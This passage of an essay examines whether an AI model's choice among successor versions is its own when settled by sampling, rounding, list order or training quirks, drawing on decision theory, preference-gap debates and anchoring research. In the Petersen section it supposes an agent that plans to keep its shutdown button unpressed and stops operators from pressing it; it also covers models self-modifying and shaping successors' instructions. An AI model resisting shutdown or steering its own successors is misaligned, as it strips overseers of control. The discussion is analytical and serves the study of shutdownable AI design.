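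*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* places the extra reason in the choice itself instead of in either option. That reason could explain why the model ought to take the decision seriously, but it doesn't favour A.

### Where the agent ends

Every verdict has a mechanism. Even when a model firmly prefers A, that preference works through weights and arithmetic. So when Premise 2 contrasts the mechanism with the agent's preferences, it must mean that something outside those preferences explains the verdict. A critic might reply that the sampler is part of the agent, so when it draws "A", the agent has settled the matter itself.

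Whether this is right depends on what the agent is. Congdon sets out four candidates that Chalmers considers. The weights alone are numbers and don't compute anything. A particular piece of hardware is a poor candidate because a service can move a conversation between machines without the user noticing. A *virtual instance* is one running copy of a model, even if several machines take turns running it. But a service can also switch models mid-conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. In the abstract of a Simons Foundation talk, he calls these agents "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

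An entity spread over many machines can still be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which reliably holds the customer's items even though many servers maintain it. Congdon accepts much of this but would count the combination of the weights, the conversation and the software that generates text as the thing people talk to.

The table shows which tie-breakers each boundary includes.

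| What the agent is | Sampler | Rounding | Training quirk | List order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Outside | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| The weights and the system that runs them | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| The thread | Inside | Inside | Inside | Arguably inside |

The last cell makes it hard to use the boundary to decide who owns the verdict. The prompt is part of the conversation, which is part of the thread. If everything inside the agent counted as the agent's own doing, so would the order of a list as soon as somebody typed it.

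Being inside the agent is neither sufficient nor necessary for ownership. Hiccups happen inside a person, but the person doesn't choose them. A coin is outside the person who tosses it, but the decision to abide by the toss is theirs. Redrawing the agent's boundary can therefore change whether premise 2 is true without showing whose verdict it was.

The boundary does raise a separate problem about authority. One thread gives the answer, but the developer then changes the weights that every other thread also uses. Thousands of conversations may be running when one answers "A", and half the others might have answered "B". A person who decides to marry commits only themselves. Even if the verdict is fully the thread's own, the thread has no obvious right to speak for the rest. Asking the model whom it speaks for may not help, because Hao and Ho were able to change what a model took itself to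 be with 1,200 short dialogues.

### One answer or the whole distribution

A model with a logit lead of 0.1 for A gives A a probability of 52.5% at a temperature of 1. Its verdict could be either the word the sampler draws or the 52.5% itself.

If the agent is the weights, the distribution seems a better candidate for its own verdict than the sampled answer, since sampling happens afterwards. But the weights fix only the logits for a given prompt, apart from rounding, and the probabilities also depend on the operator's temperature setting. A distribution also doesn't settle which successor the developer should install. The developer could ask 1,001 separate threads and follow the majority, and A would then win about 94% of the time. Much like a lower temperature, a majority vote turns a negligible lead into a nearly certain result.

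For a thread, the verdict is the word the sampler draws. Once "A" is in the conversation, the model continues from there and may defend A with arguments it would not have produced if the sampler had drawn "B".

The draw might also determine who is answering. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes language models as playing roles, and sometimes a whole distribution of characters at once. Suppose some of these characters put honesty first and others put kindness first, much like the several orderings Chawla and colleagues fitted to models' answers. If an early random draw brings out an honest character, that character prefers A, and its preference explains the verdict. Premise 2 is then false of that character, though nobody's preference explains why the honest character turned up.

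### Five ways to arrive at A

The accounts disagree most clearly over cases where the model prefers both successors, A and B, to K and answers "A", but none of its other behaviour shows a ranking of A against B.

- **Random draw.** A and B have equal logits, and the sampler draws A.
- **Rounding error.** B's exact logit is higher by 0.05, but rounding erases the lead, and the software takes A.
- **Training quirk.** The model answers "A" in either order and in every wording. With another random seed, it would have answered "B" just as consistently.
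- **Neutral order.** The model takes whatever comes first, and A comes first because the list is alphabetical.
- **Rigged order.** The model takes whatever comes first, and a manager who wants A has put it there for that reason.

| Account | Random draw | Rounding error | Training quirk | Neutral order | Rigged order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict premise 1 | Not its own | Not its own | Not its own, unless the quirk is a preference | Not its own | Not its own |
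| Picking | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| Revealed preference | Shows no preference for A | Shows one only on that system | Shows a preference for A | Shows a preference for the first slot | Shows a preference for the first slot |
| Endorsement | Probably passes | Uncertain | Probably passes, perhaps because of the quirk | Probably passes | May well fail |

Chang's account isn't in the table because its answer is the same in all five cases. On that account, the verdict is the model's own if the model commits itself to A.

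The random draw is most clearly a case of picking, since it gives no reason against A or for B. The rounding error is harder to classify because B's lead of 0.05 could have come from a weak preference for B that the tester missed. In that case, the model's preferences did settle the choice and the computer made a mistake, like someone who reaches for the coffee and takes down the decaf. But if the model's preferences really don't decide between A and B, the 0.05 doesn't represent a preference, and losing it to rounding is no more a mistake than losing a coin toss. The logits are the same in both cases, so reading them can't show whether the model slipped or picked.

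The training quirk divides the accounts most sharply. An accidental origin isn't enough to disqualify a preference, because many human preferences also come from accidents. Someone may love the sea only because their parents happened to live near it, and the love is still theirs. What the quirk responds to matters more than its origin. If the model favours A for its honesty, it should also tend to be frank about the novel, and it should give up a little speed to keep A's honesty. If it does, the quirk is a preference after all, and the verdict is the model's own even by the strict standard. If the model shows none of this and merely favours the name "A", the quirk is closer to the habit of answering 7 when asked for a random digit.

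The firmness of the answer doesn't help to decide between these. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with *converting*, in which people feel that they have no alternative and are typically moved by causes or motives rather than reasons. She also suspects that people sometimes make a difficult choice feel like a conversion to avoid facing it as a choice. A model that insists on A may have just as little reason for insisting.

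The two list orders are the most revealing pair because nothing inside the model distinguishes them. The prompt, weights, logits and answer are the same in both cases. Any account based only on the model, including picking and revealed preference, therefore has to treat them alike. Yet the manager's involvement seems to matter more than any difference between the other cases.

Champagne mentions that firms spend a lot of money to have their products placed in conspicuous spots. A supermarket shopper who takes the prominent can still takes it on purpose, but the firm's reasons explain why it was that can. Likewise, if the manager rigged the list, the manager's reasons explain why the model took A rather than B. If the list was alphabetical, nobody's reasons explain it. The developer could truthfully tell the customer in both cases that the model picked A, but in the rigged case this would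 be badly misleading, because the manager chose A and used the model to announce it.

Endorsement can separate the two cases if K objects when it hears about the manager. But a model with no preference between A and B might also not mind who arranged the list, and then the manager gets A with the model's approval. If K knew about the arrangement in advance and agreed to it, then in Stone's terms it has deferred to the manager. The decision to defer is K's own, although the choice of A is still the manager's.

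## Whether an agent can choose its own tie-breaker

If a model objects to having a manager or a rounding error settle the choices its preferences leave open, it could adopt a rule for them in advance, as people do when they agree to toss a coin. The model would then have chosen its own tie-breaker. But its preferences may not settle which of the many possible rules to adopt.

### The regress

Suppose the model is still K, and its developer finished successor B a day after successor A. The model considers three rules. The *stay* rule keeps the model as K. The *alphabetical* rule picks the successor whose name comes first, which is A. The *newest* rule picks the successor finished last, which is B.

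If the model cares only about which successor a rule produces, ranking the rules is the same as ranking K, A and B. If its preferences are circular, as in the earlier example, it prefers the alphabetical rule to the newest rule (A to B), the newest rule to the stay rule (B to K), and the stay rule to the alphabetical rule (K to A). If it instead prefers both A and B to K but has a gap between A and B, it can reject the stay rule but has the same gap between the other two rules.

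This happens with any set of rules. Let *o*(*r*) be the outcome of rule *r*. An agent that ranks rules only by their outcomes has *r* ≽ *s* exactly when *o*(*r*) ≽ *o*(*s*), so every gap or cycle among the outcomes reappears among the rules that lead to them. Adding levels of higher rules to select among the three doesn't help, because the model would judge each higher rule by which lower rule it selects, and so by the same three outcomes.

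The model could also apply each rule to the choice of rules. The stay rule keeps whichever rule is already in force, the alphabetical rule selects itself, and the newest rule selects whichever rule the model thought of last. Each rule can select itself under the right circumstances, so self-selection gives the model no reason to favour any of them.

A lottery looks more promising, at least for the cycle. Suppose the model draws K, A or B with equal probability and compares two rules by how likely each is to give the outcome it prefers. Against the alphabetical rule, which always gives A, the lottery does better when it draws K, worse when it draws B, and the same when it draws A. The lottery is evenly matched with the other two rules in the same way, so no fixed rule beats it. But if the lottery gives A, the model then prefers K and would rather have used the stay rule.

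### Legislatures with circular majorities

Condorcet showed that majority votes can form the same kind of cycle as the model's preferences, so majority rule alone doesn't explain why real legislatures reach stable decisions. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued that procedures create this stability by keeping some comparisons from coming to a vote.

For example, a committee might use its control of the agenda to block any vote between K and A. A would then be undefeated, because it beats B and never faces K. If the committee blocked the vote between A and B instead, B would be undefeated, and if it blocked the vote between B and K, K would be. Blocking a vote breaks the cycle, and the choice of which vote to block determines the winner. Shepsle called this kind of result a "structure-induced equilibrium" in 1979.

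Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, replied that people choose procedures too. Those who keep losing under a set of rules will try to change it, so a conflict over outcomes becomes a conflict over institutions. He described institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", which change more slowly than votes but have no firmer foundation. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, discusses a response that treats the rules as part of the equilibrium, so that a rule lasts if the players themselves want to keep playing that way.

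A model with circular preferences is in much the same position as the legislature. Whatever option the rule selects, the model prefers another, which gives it a motive to amend the rule. If the model can rewrite its own rules, it may switch from choosing the first option alphabetically to staying as it is, then to choosing the newest option, and then back again.

But legislators who lose a vote usually keep their seats and their opinions. A model that becomes A may not keep K's preferences, and A then decides whether to amend the rule. The kind of instability Riker described could therefore end as soon as a self-modification takes effect.

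The analogy is also weaker for gaps. If the model can't rank A and B, choosing A doesn't override a preference for B, so the model has no overridden preference that would lead it to contest the rule. An exception is a model that seems to have a gap because it switches between two opposed orderings. If the rule goes against one ordering in one conversation, the model could return to that ordering in the next and object. Even then, it might be unable to do anything about the rule, because developers usually control the software that applies it.

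### Other reasons to prefer a rule

The regress depends on the model caring only about successors, but rules also differ in how much work they take and how easily someone can manipulate them. The table adds a public draw, in which the developer publishes the options and then chooses among them using a random number that nobody could have known when they were published, such as a later state lottery result.

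| Rule | Result | Work involved | How someone could rig it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | K | None | Install the wanted successor before asking |
| Alphabetical | A | Almost none | Rename a successor |
| Newest | B | Almost none | Finish the wanted successor last |
| Public draw | K, A or B | Someone has to run the draw | Very difficult after the options are public |

A model that dislikes manipulation has a good reason to choose the public draw, even if it can't rank A and B. Anyone can also check the draw easily by looking up the number and repeating the calculation. A language model's ordinary sampling is harder to check unless the operator has saved the random seed and everything else that affected the answer.

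However, such reasons may not be enough if the model simply adds them to the value of the successors. Suppose the alphabetical rule uses slightly fewer resources than the newest rule. The model is then choosing between A with a small saving and B. The saving would break a tie but might not close a gap in the model's preferences. It also wouldn't break the cycle if the model prefers K to A by more than the saving is worth.

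The model could treat effort separately and consider it only when comparing the successors doesn't settle the choice. This works, but "when in doubt, take the option that needs the least effort" is itself a rule for undetermined choices. A model that already has this rule presumably got it from training. A model without it has to decide whether to adopt it instead of "when in doubt, take the option that is hardest to rig". The two rules give different results in the table, where the stay rule needs the least effort and the public draw is the hardest to rig.

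An agent with firm views about procedures can stop the regress for a good reason. Its preferences then determine which rule it uses, but not which successor it becomes. For example, a model that chooses the public draw has a reason to let chance decide and may endorse the procedure, but it still has no reason to become A rather than B.

The model could also adopt the alphabetical rule without having a reason to prefer it, just as some shoppers always take the left-hand can. Any agent that acts has to stop choosing between rules at some level, because it can't work through infinitely many. But if the sampler happens to output "alphabetical" instead of "newest", the sampler has in effect selected A.

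Picking a rule still makes a practical difference, because a developer can read the rule before any offer arrives. It also replaces many small accidents with one larger one. A model that tosses a coin whenever honesty and kindness conflict will favour each about half the time. If it instead happens to pick the rule "take the more honest successor", it will favour honesty in every later conflict of this kind.

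### A contract between two pizza eaters

Besides needing a way to choose, an agent may have another reason to close the gaps in its preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent can better satisfy its original preferences by committing in advance to a more complete set. Wentworth had previously argued that an agent could have gaps without losing anything.

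In their example, John and David share a pizza and sometimes get an offer to swap it for one with another topping. Either can veto a swap, so the pair prefers one topping to another only if both of them do. The table gives their utilities for three of the toppings.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the others. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though making both trades would get them pepperoni, which they both like better.

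The solution is a contract in which John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If the second kind of offer is much more common, David would lose too much anchovy, so a random draw at signing determines whether each of them gives up his veto. Raising the probability that John gives up his veto makes anchovy more frequent, and raising David's makes it less frequent, so some combination leaves its frequency unchanged. With that combination, the only overall effect is that the pair sometimes gets pepperoni instead of mushroom.

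The argument covers any agent that prefers one option to another but can't rank a third option against either. Wentworth and Lorell call this *strong incompleteness*. The model meets the condition if it prefers the faster successor A+ to A and can't rank B against either. They conclude that such preferences are unstable because the agent would gain by committing to more complete ones, and that it would keep doing so until it maximises a single utility function.

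### What the contract leaves open

Some invented numbers show how much the contract leaves undecided. Suppose 20% of the time the pair has mushroom and is offered anchovy, and the other 80% it has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. Without a contract, John's average utility is 1.2 and David's is 2.6. Under the contract, John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability *q*.

| *q* | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's gain | David's gain |
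|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1/4 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell's method gives *q* = 1/4, which keeps anchovy at 80%. But John and David both gain from any *q* between 1/8 and 1/2, and within that range a change that helps one hurts the other. Their gains are equal at 1/4, but this has no special significance, because doubling all of John's utilities would make his gain twice David's without changing his preferences.

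Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that when an agent has many gaps at once, they haven't established which distribution it will draw its new preferences from, and they write that "all we have left is a bargaining problem". When two people bargain, the result depends on things like who is hungrier. A single model with a gap between honesty and kindness may contain no separate parties to bargain, so some feature of its design or training has to determine the result.

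The random draw can leave two copies of the model with different values, even if they start with the same preferences and the same contract. Suppose A replaces mushroom, A+ replaces pepperoni, and B replaces anchovy. With *q* = 1/4, the model ends up preferring A+ to B one time in four. The other three times, it prefers B to A but still refuses to exchange B for A+.

Even a completed ordering doesn't fix how much weight each set of values gets. Suppose the pair agrees to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight *w* on John's and 1 − *w* on David's. Any *w* between 1/3 and 2/3 puts pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. But *w* still affects whether they prefer anchovy for certain or an even chance of pepperoni or mushroom. With *w* = 0.4, anchovy is worth 2.2 and the gamble 1.9, so they take anchovy. With *w* = 0.6, the values are 1.8 and 2.1, so they gamble. For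 a model, the weight determines how much kindness it will give up for a certain amount of honesty. This trade-off may be the most important fact about its new values, and the requirement that both sides gain allows a wide range of weights.

### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, proposed using preference gaps to design AI systems that allow people to shut them down. The idea is that an agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown won't use resources to influence when someone presses the shutdown button. The proposal may not work if capable agents tend to close their gaps.

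Thornley replied that the pizza argument assumes the pair short-sightedly refuses any swap that either person dislikes at that moment. If they know an offer of pepperoni will follow, they can accept anchovy and then accept pepperoni, without any contract. He proposed a rule called *Caprice*: reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good by every one of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one, and choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. An agent that follows Caprice already gets the benefit the contract was supposed to provide.

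A short-sighted agent misses out on pepperoni, but it doesn't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that their pair is far-sighted when signing and short-sighted when trading. They suggest that a designer, evolution or the training process could do the far-sighted part. That suggestion weakens their claim about what agents will do to themselves, but it may describe language models realistically. Training could close gaps in a model's preferences because doing so improves its results, without any deliberation by the model.

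Thornley also showed that closing a gap doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted model chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. In half of all cases, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, an improved version of B, so choosing B is a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. A designer who wanted to prevent mistakes would therefore have no reason to commit the model to A or to B.

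If the A+ cases made up 60% instead, always choosing B would reduce the chance of a mistake to 40%. The designer might then give the model a firm preference for B because of how common each offer was, which has nothing to do with whether kindness matters more than honesty.

Wentworth objected that a real agent often doesn't know which trades it will be offered. John and David may have to decide whether to accept anchovy without knowing whether anyone will offer pepperoni. Thornley answered that they can treat accepting anchovy as a gamble with estimated probabilities and apply Caprice to the gamble. This seems right. Bad estimates would sometimes leave them worse off, but that is also true of an agent with complete preferences.

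Another weakness, which Thornley concedes, is that Caprice allows an agent to keep its gaps but gives it little motive to protect them. An agent that prefers A to B has a reason to resist a change that would make it prefer B, because it would then choose the option it now likes less. An agent with a gap between A and B has no such reason, because it considers neither option worse.

### Petersen's rule and Wentworth's answer

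*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) supports the case for gaps with a set of theorems. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any of them that was not worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule can avoid plans that are worse by its own preferences than another available plan, even when it is uncertain about the future. The proofs assume that the agent's preferences have no cycle containing a strict preference, so they don't apply to a model with circular preferences.

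Repeated choices might still force the agent to act more and more as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows which choices it may face. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start, and its later choices only carry out that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward one, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have set off toward the other.

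Unexpected offers can cause some trammelling. Suppose the model turns down A+ in favour of B and then, to its surprise, can exchange B for A. It has no preference between A and B, but it has to refuse because it would end up with something worse than the A+ it turned down. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If the model can rank honest successors against each other and kind successors against each other, but never an honest one against a kind one, then it can still choose either the best honest successor or the best kind one, however many choices it has already made.

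Wentworth answered that under the rule the agent still completes its preferences, but all at once. The agent somehow picks a plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Nobody could predict which plan it would pick, but that is little comfort, because an agent with a shutdown button might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop its operators from pressing it.

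Petersen replied that choosing B from A, A+ and B does not show that the agent prefers B to A+, because it might choose A+ if offered the same three options again. Petersen also pointed out that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to stop the agent from interfering with the button, but had not yet worked out formally how the rule and those requirements would interact.

Petersen is right about what the agent prefers, and Wentworth is right that operators have to deal with the consequences of what it does. Wentworth's point is stronger when the agent can modify itself, because Petersen's test requires someone to offer the three options again to an agent with the same preferences. A model that planned to become B may no longer have those preferences once it has carried out the plan.

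Thornley and Petersen have the better argument about whether capable agents must complete their preferences, because a far-sighted agent can avoid the losses in the pizza example without doing so. Wentworth and Lorell have therefore shown at most that training or a designer might complete an agent's preferences. But neither side's method removes the need for a tie-breaker. The contract needs something to set its terms and then a random draw. Caprice and Dynamic Strong Maximality both leave the agent to choose arbitrarily among the remaining plans. If a model can't rank A and B and no further offers will follow, both rules permit either successor, and the sampler, the order of the list or an accident of training still has to determine which one is chosen.

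## How an arbitrary first step becomes a lasting preference

Suppose a model has no preference between answer A, which favors honesty, and answer B, which favors kindness, and it gives A because the sampler happened to draw that token. A week later it faces a similar choice. If the first answer left no trace, the odds are the same as before. But an arbitrary answer can leave traces that influence later ones, and the model may eventually come to prefer honesty to kindness.

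The answer may stay in the text that the model reads before it answers again. Developers may train the model on that answer, or the model may write it into its successor's instructions. Developers may also install A, which then evaluates every later offer by its own values.

### An answer that stays in the conversation

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how one answer affects the next in 22 open models from four families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The test used 120 subjects (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and six yes/no questions about each, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess dangerous?" Pairing every question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, gives 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all.

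For each pair, Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so that token must account for any difference in how the model answered the second question. Armstrong calls this difference the *coupling*:

coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

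In 20 of the 22 models, changing the one token moved the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 17 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it moved by 71 points.

These averages probably understate the effect on undetermined choices. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises 99% only to 99.6%. In about two thirds of the pairs, the models already gave their second answer a probability of at least 99%, so the first answer could do little to change it.

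In 15 of the 19 models with instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely in more than half of the question pairs. Some of this is consistency, since a model that has called a tomato a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable. But a test with different instructions showed that the meaning of the questions can't be the whole explanation.

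### The direction that carries the answer

While a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list in every layer. Armstrong subtracted the list for a "No" answer from the list for a "Yes" answer to the same question. Each difference is a direction in the space of possible lists. Armstrong then averaged these directions over many questions to get one shared direction for each model.

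Armstrong then removed the direction while the model was running, by replacing the list's component along it with an average value at every token in a range of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, however confident the model had been about its second answer. Removing a random direction left at least 75%. This is strong evidence that the models use the direction to carry an answer forward, because Armstrong changed the models rather than only observing them.

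However, the direction seems to carry little about the subject, since it is much the same for chess as for politicians. Removing it also changed how some models answered a single question with no earlier answer in context. Even in the gentlest version of the test, two Qwen3 models gave the same answer as before to only 60% and 66% of such questions. The direction is therefore partly a general leaning towards "Yes" or "No". A model that has accepted successor A may carry forward a readiness to accept changes more than any attachment to honesty.

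The direction's effect on later questions also differs between models. When Armstrong pushed three base models (models before instruction tuning) a fixed distance towards "Yes", the push had the opposite effect on 0% to 21% of questions. This happened on 14% to 49% of questions in their instruction-tuned versions, and on 96% in one later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

That release's answers also depended strongly on its system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model. The coupling was positive in 12% of pairs with a prompt to answer as an adult taking a survey, and in 81% with a prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant. The ten components that did most to pass on the first answer under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. In the other five models Armstrong compared, the corresponding components had effects in the same direction under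 both prompts. An operator who rewords a system prompt could thus turn answers that reinforce themselves into answers that counteract themselves, probably without noticing.

Armstrong's questions were short and offered only two answers, and none were about a model changing itself. The models also hadn't chosen their first answers.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted much further when the prompt suggested that it could choose which essay to write. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one.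 The psychology news site PsyPost adds that this happened even though the researchers had told the model not to base its answers on the essay.

Lehr and colleagues interpret the effect of choice as a functional analogue of a human sense of self, though they also say it is unclear how closely the model's behaviour reflects what happens in people. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that GPT-4o had just produced a page of praise or criticism, and a model that predicts text tends to continue in the same vein. This doesn't explain why apparent choice made the shift larger, but the difference in wording between a prompt that offers a choice and one that gives an order could be responsible.

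The experimenters nudged the model towards one side, so the essays were not tie-breaks either. The result matters for predicting self-modification mainly because the earlier text still influenced the model despite an instruction to disregard it. A developer can't assume that telling a model to consider a second offer afresh will make it do so.

### Arbitrary prices, orderly valuations

People show a similar pattern with prices. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay for it. The students had a real chance of having to buy something at these prices.

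The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. The level of their prices was arbitrary but the order was sensible, so an economist who saw only one student's prices would have found nothing wrong with them.

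The researchers suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Suppose someone would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. A price of $25 falls inside that range, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy. If the person says yes, for whatever reason, that answer becomes a precedent, and the better bottle must now be worth more than $25. Grace's creature, which would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, could settle on a rate of twelve in the same way.

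The effect did not fade with experience. In another experiment, 132 people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Everyone asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds, even though the participants had heard the noise and so knew what they were pricing.

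Earlier suggestions also had more effect than later ones. When the researchers suggested 10, 50 and then 90 cents for three different noises, people asked for 45 cents for the last noise. When the suggestions came in the opposite order, people asked for 63 cents. The first group asked for less even though its most recent suggestion was higher.

Auctions did not remove the effect of the arbitrary starting point. Bids converged within small groups whose members had all considered the same hypothetical payment, but groups that had considered different payments stayed far apart. Copies of an AI that share an arbitrary starting point and consult each other might likewise agree without any of them having a better reason for its view.

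However, the influence seems narrow. People who started from a higher number demanded more money to hear the noise, but the number had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. Similarly, a model that had put honesty first in a question about novels might put it first again in a question about poems, without becoming any more willing to accept an honest successor.

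Later work suggests that the effect is smaller than these figures imply. In *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with 132 people. A replication paper quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* describes the effects they found as weaker and not statistically significant, and concludes from its own data that such effects are real but small. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) object in a Data Colada blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the repeat results were entirely consistent with the original ones. A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a sizeable effect, so this dispute casts more doubt on the effect's size than on its existence.

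### Liking what one has chosen

For more than 60 years, psychologists have also studied whether choosing something makes a person like it more (Lee and Holyoak, 2024). In the classic method, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Usually the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls.

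In an influential 2010 paper, *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen criticized this method. Ratings are imprecise, so a choice can reveal a preference that the first ratings missed. Suppose someone's real liking for two mugs is 7 and 5, but they happen to rate both at 6 the first time. They choose the mug they like more, and on average their second ratings are 7 and 5. The ratings have moved two points apart, although the person's preferences never changed.

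Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though they partly rescued it. They also pointed out that ratings spread apart even when people choose blind, and a blind choice can't reveal what someone likes. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of studies designed to avoid the flaw in the original experiments and concluded that the effect is real. However, one experiment in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* found no change when participants had explicitly compared the items. On balance, the evidence favours a real effect, but the original experiments were poor evidence of it.

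In the human study closest to Armstrong's, Johansson et al. (2013) gave people a false record of their own choice. Participants chose one of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other, a method called choice blindness. When participants chose again later, they picked the face they had originally rejected more often, and they rated it as more attractive. Their original preference can't explain this, because it favoured the other face. In both studies, the record of a choice had an effect even though nobody had made that choice.

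When a developer watches a model pick A and then praise A, the model may have preferred A all along, which is the problem Chen and Risen raised. The developer can avoid it by writing "A" into one copy of the conversation and "B" into another, as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No".

### Pólya's urn

If each decision makes similar ones more likely, a model's behaviour can become steady even though no one can predict where it will settle. The standard illustration is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Here, a red draw represents a decision that puts honesty first, and a blue draw represents one that puts kindness first.

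The chance of drawing red twice at the start is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of drawing blue twice is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After *n* draws, each sequence with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying these gives 1/(*n* + 1), which doesn't depend on *k*, so every number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely.

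In each run, the share of red balls settles, with probability 1, on a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Similarly, if two copies of a model start out identical, one might end up putting honesty first 90% of the time and the other 20%.

The first draw matters most. If it is red, the expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and red has a 3/4 chance of ending up in the majority. The expected final share always equals the current share, so drawing red from an urn of *N* balls leaves red's expected final share 1/(*N* + 1) higher than drawing blue would. That difference is 1/3 at the start and only 1/101 once the urn holds 100 balls.

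The unpredictability comes from the added balls, not from the random draws alone, as two variations show.

| After each draw | Chance of red after a first red | Long-run share of red draws |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ball back and add one of the same colour | 2/3 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Put the ball back | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Put the ball back and add one of the other colour | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Putting the ball back without adding another is like starting every conversation afresh. The third rule, under which a tie-break makes the opposite decision more likely next time, resembles the models that were less likely to say "Yes" again after a first "Yes". An observer can predict the long-run share before the first draw under both of these rules, but under Pólya's rule even a model that has become steady could have settled at a different share.

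Reinforcement can also be stronger than in Pólya's urn. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, a first red makes a second red 80% likely, and eventually every draw gives the same colour. Before the first draw, either colour was equally likely to become the permanent one.

No experiment described here shows which rule a language model follows. Armstrong tested the effect of a single earlier answer, and the effects of a hundred answers might add up, level off or cancel out.

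### Training the answer into a successor

Text in a conversation affects only that conversation, but training can make a tie-break permanent. The earlier model answers "A" 52.5% of the time and "B" otherwise. Suppose the developer asks it once, rewrites its answer in a thousand different ways, and trains the next version on the results. The next version will strongly favour whichever answer the sampler drew, even though the two were almost equally likely.

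If the developer instead asked a thousand times in separate conversations, about 525 of the answers would be "A", and a successor trained on all of them would learn to be almost evenly divided. This training set is the same size as the first, but it contains a thousand random draws instead of one. If the developer then kept only the majority answer, the successor would again learn a firm preference, this time usually for A.

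A model can also pass on a tie-break in writing. If K helps draft its successor's instructions and happens to write "put honesty first", the successor will read that line at the start of every conversation. It can't tell from the line that K was just as likely to write "put kindness first". K could add a note explaining this, and the successor might then treat the rule as provisional. In Hao and Ho's experiments, models usually favoured their own trained self-description when they configured a successor, so such accidents could last more than one generation.

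### A successor that judges by its own values

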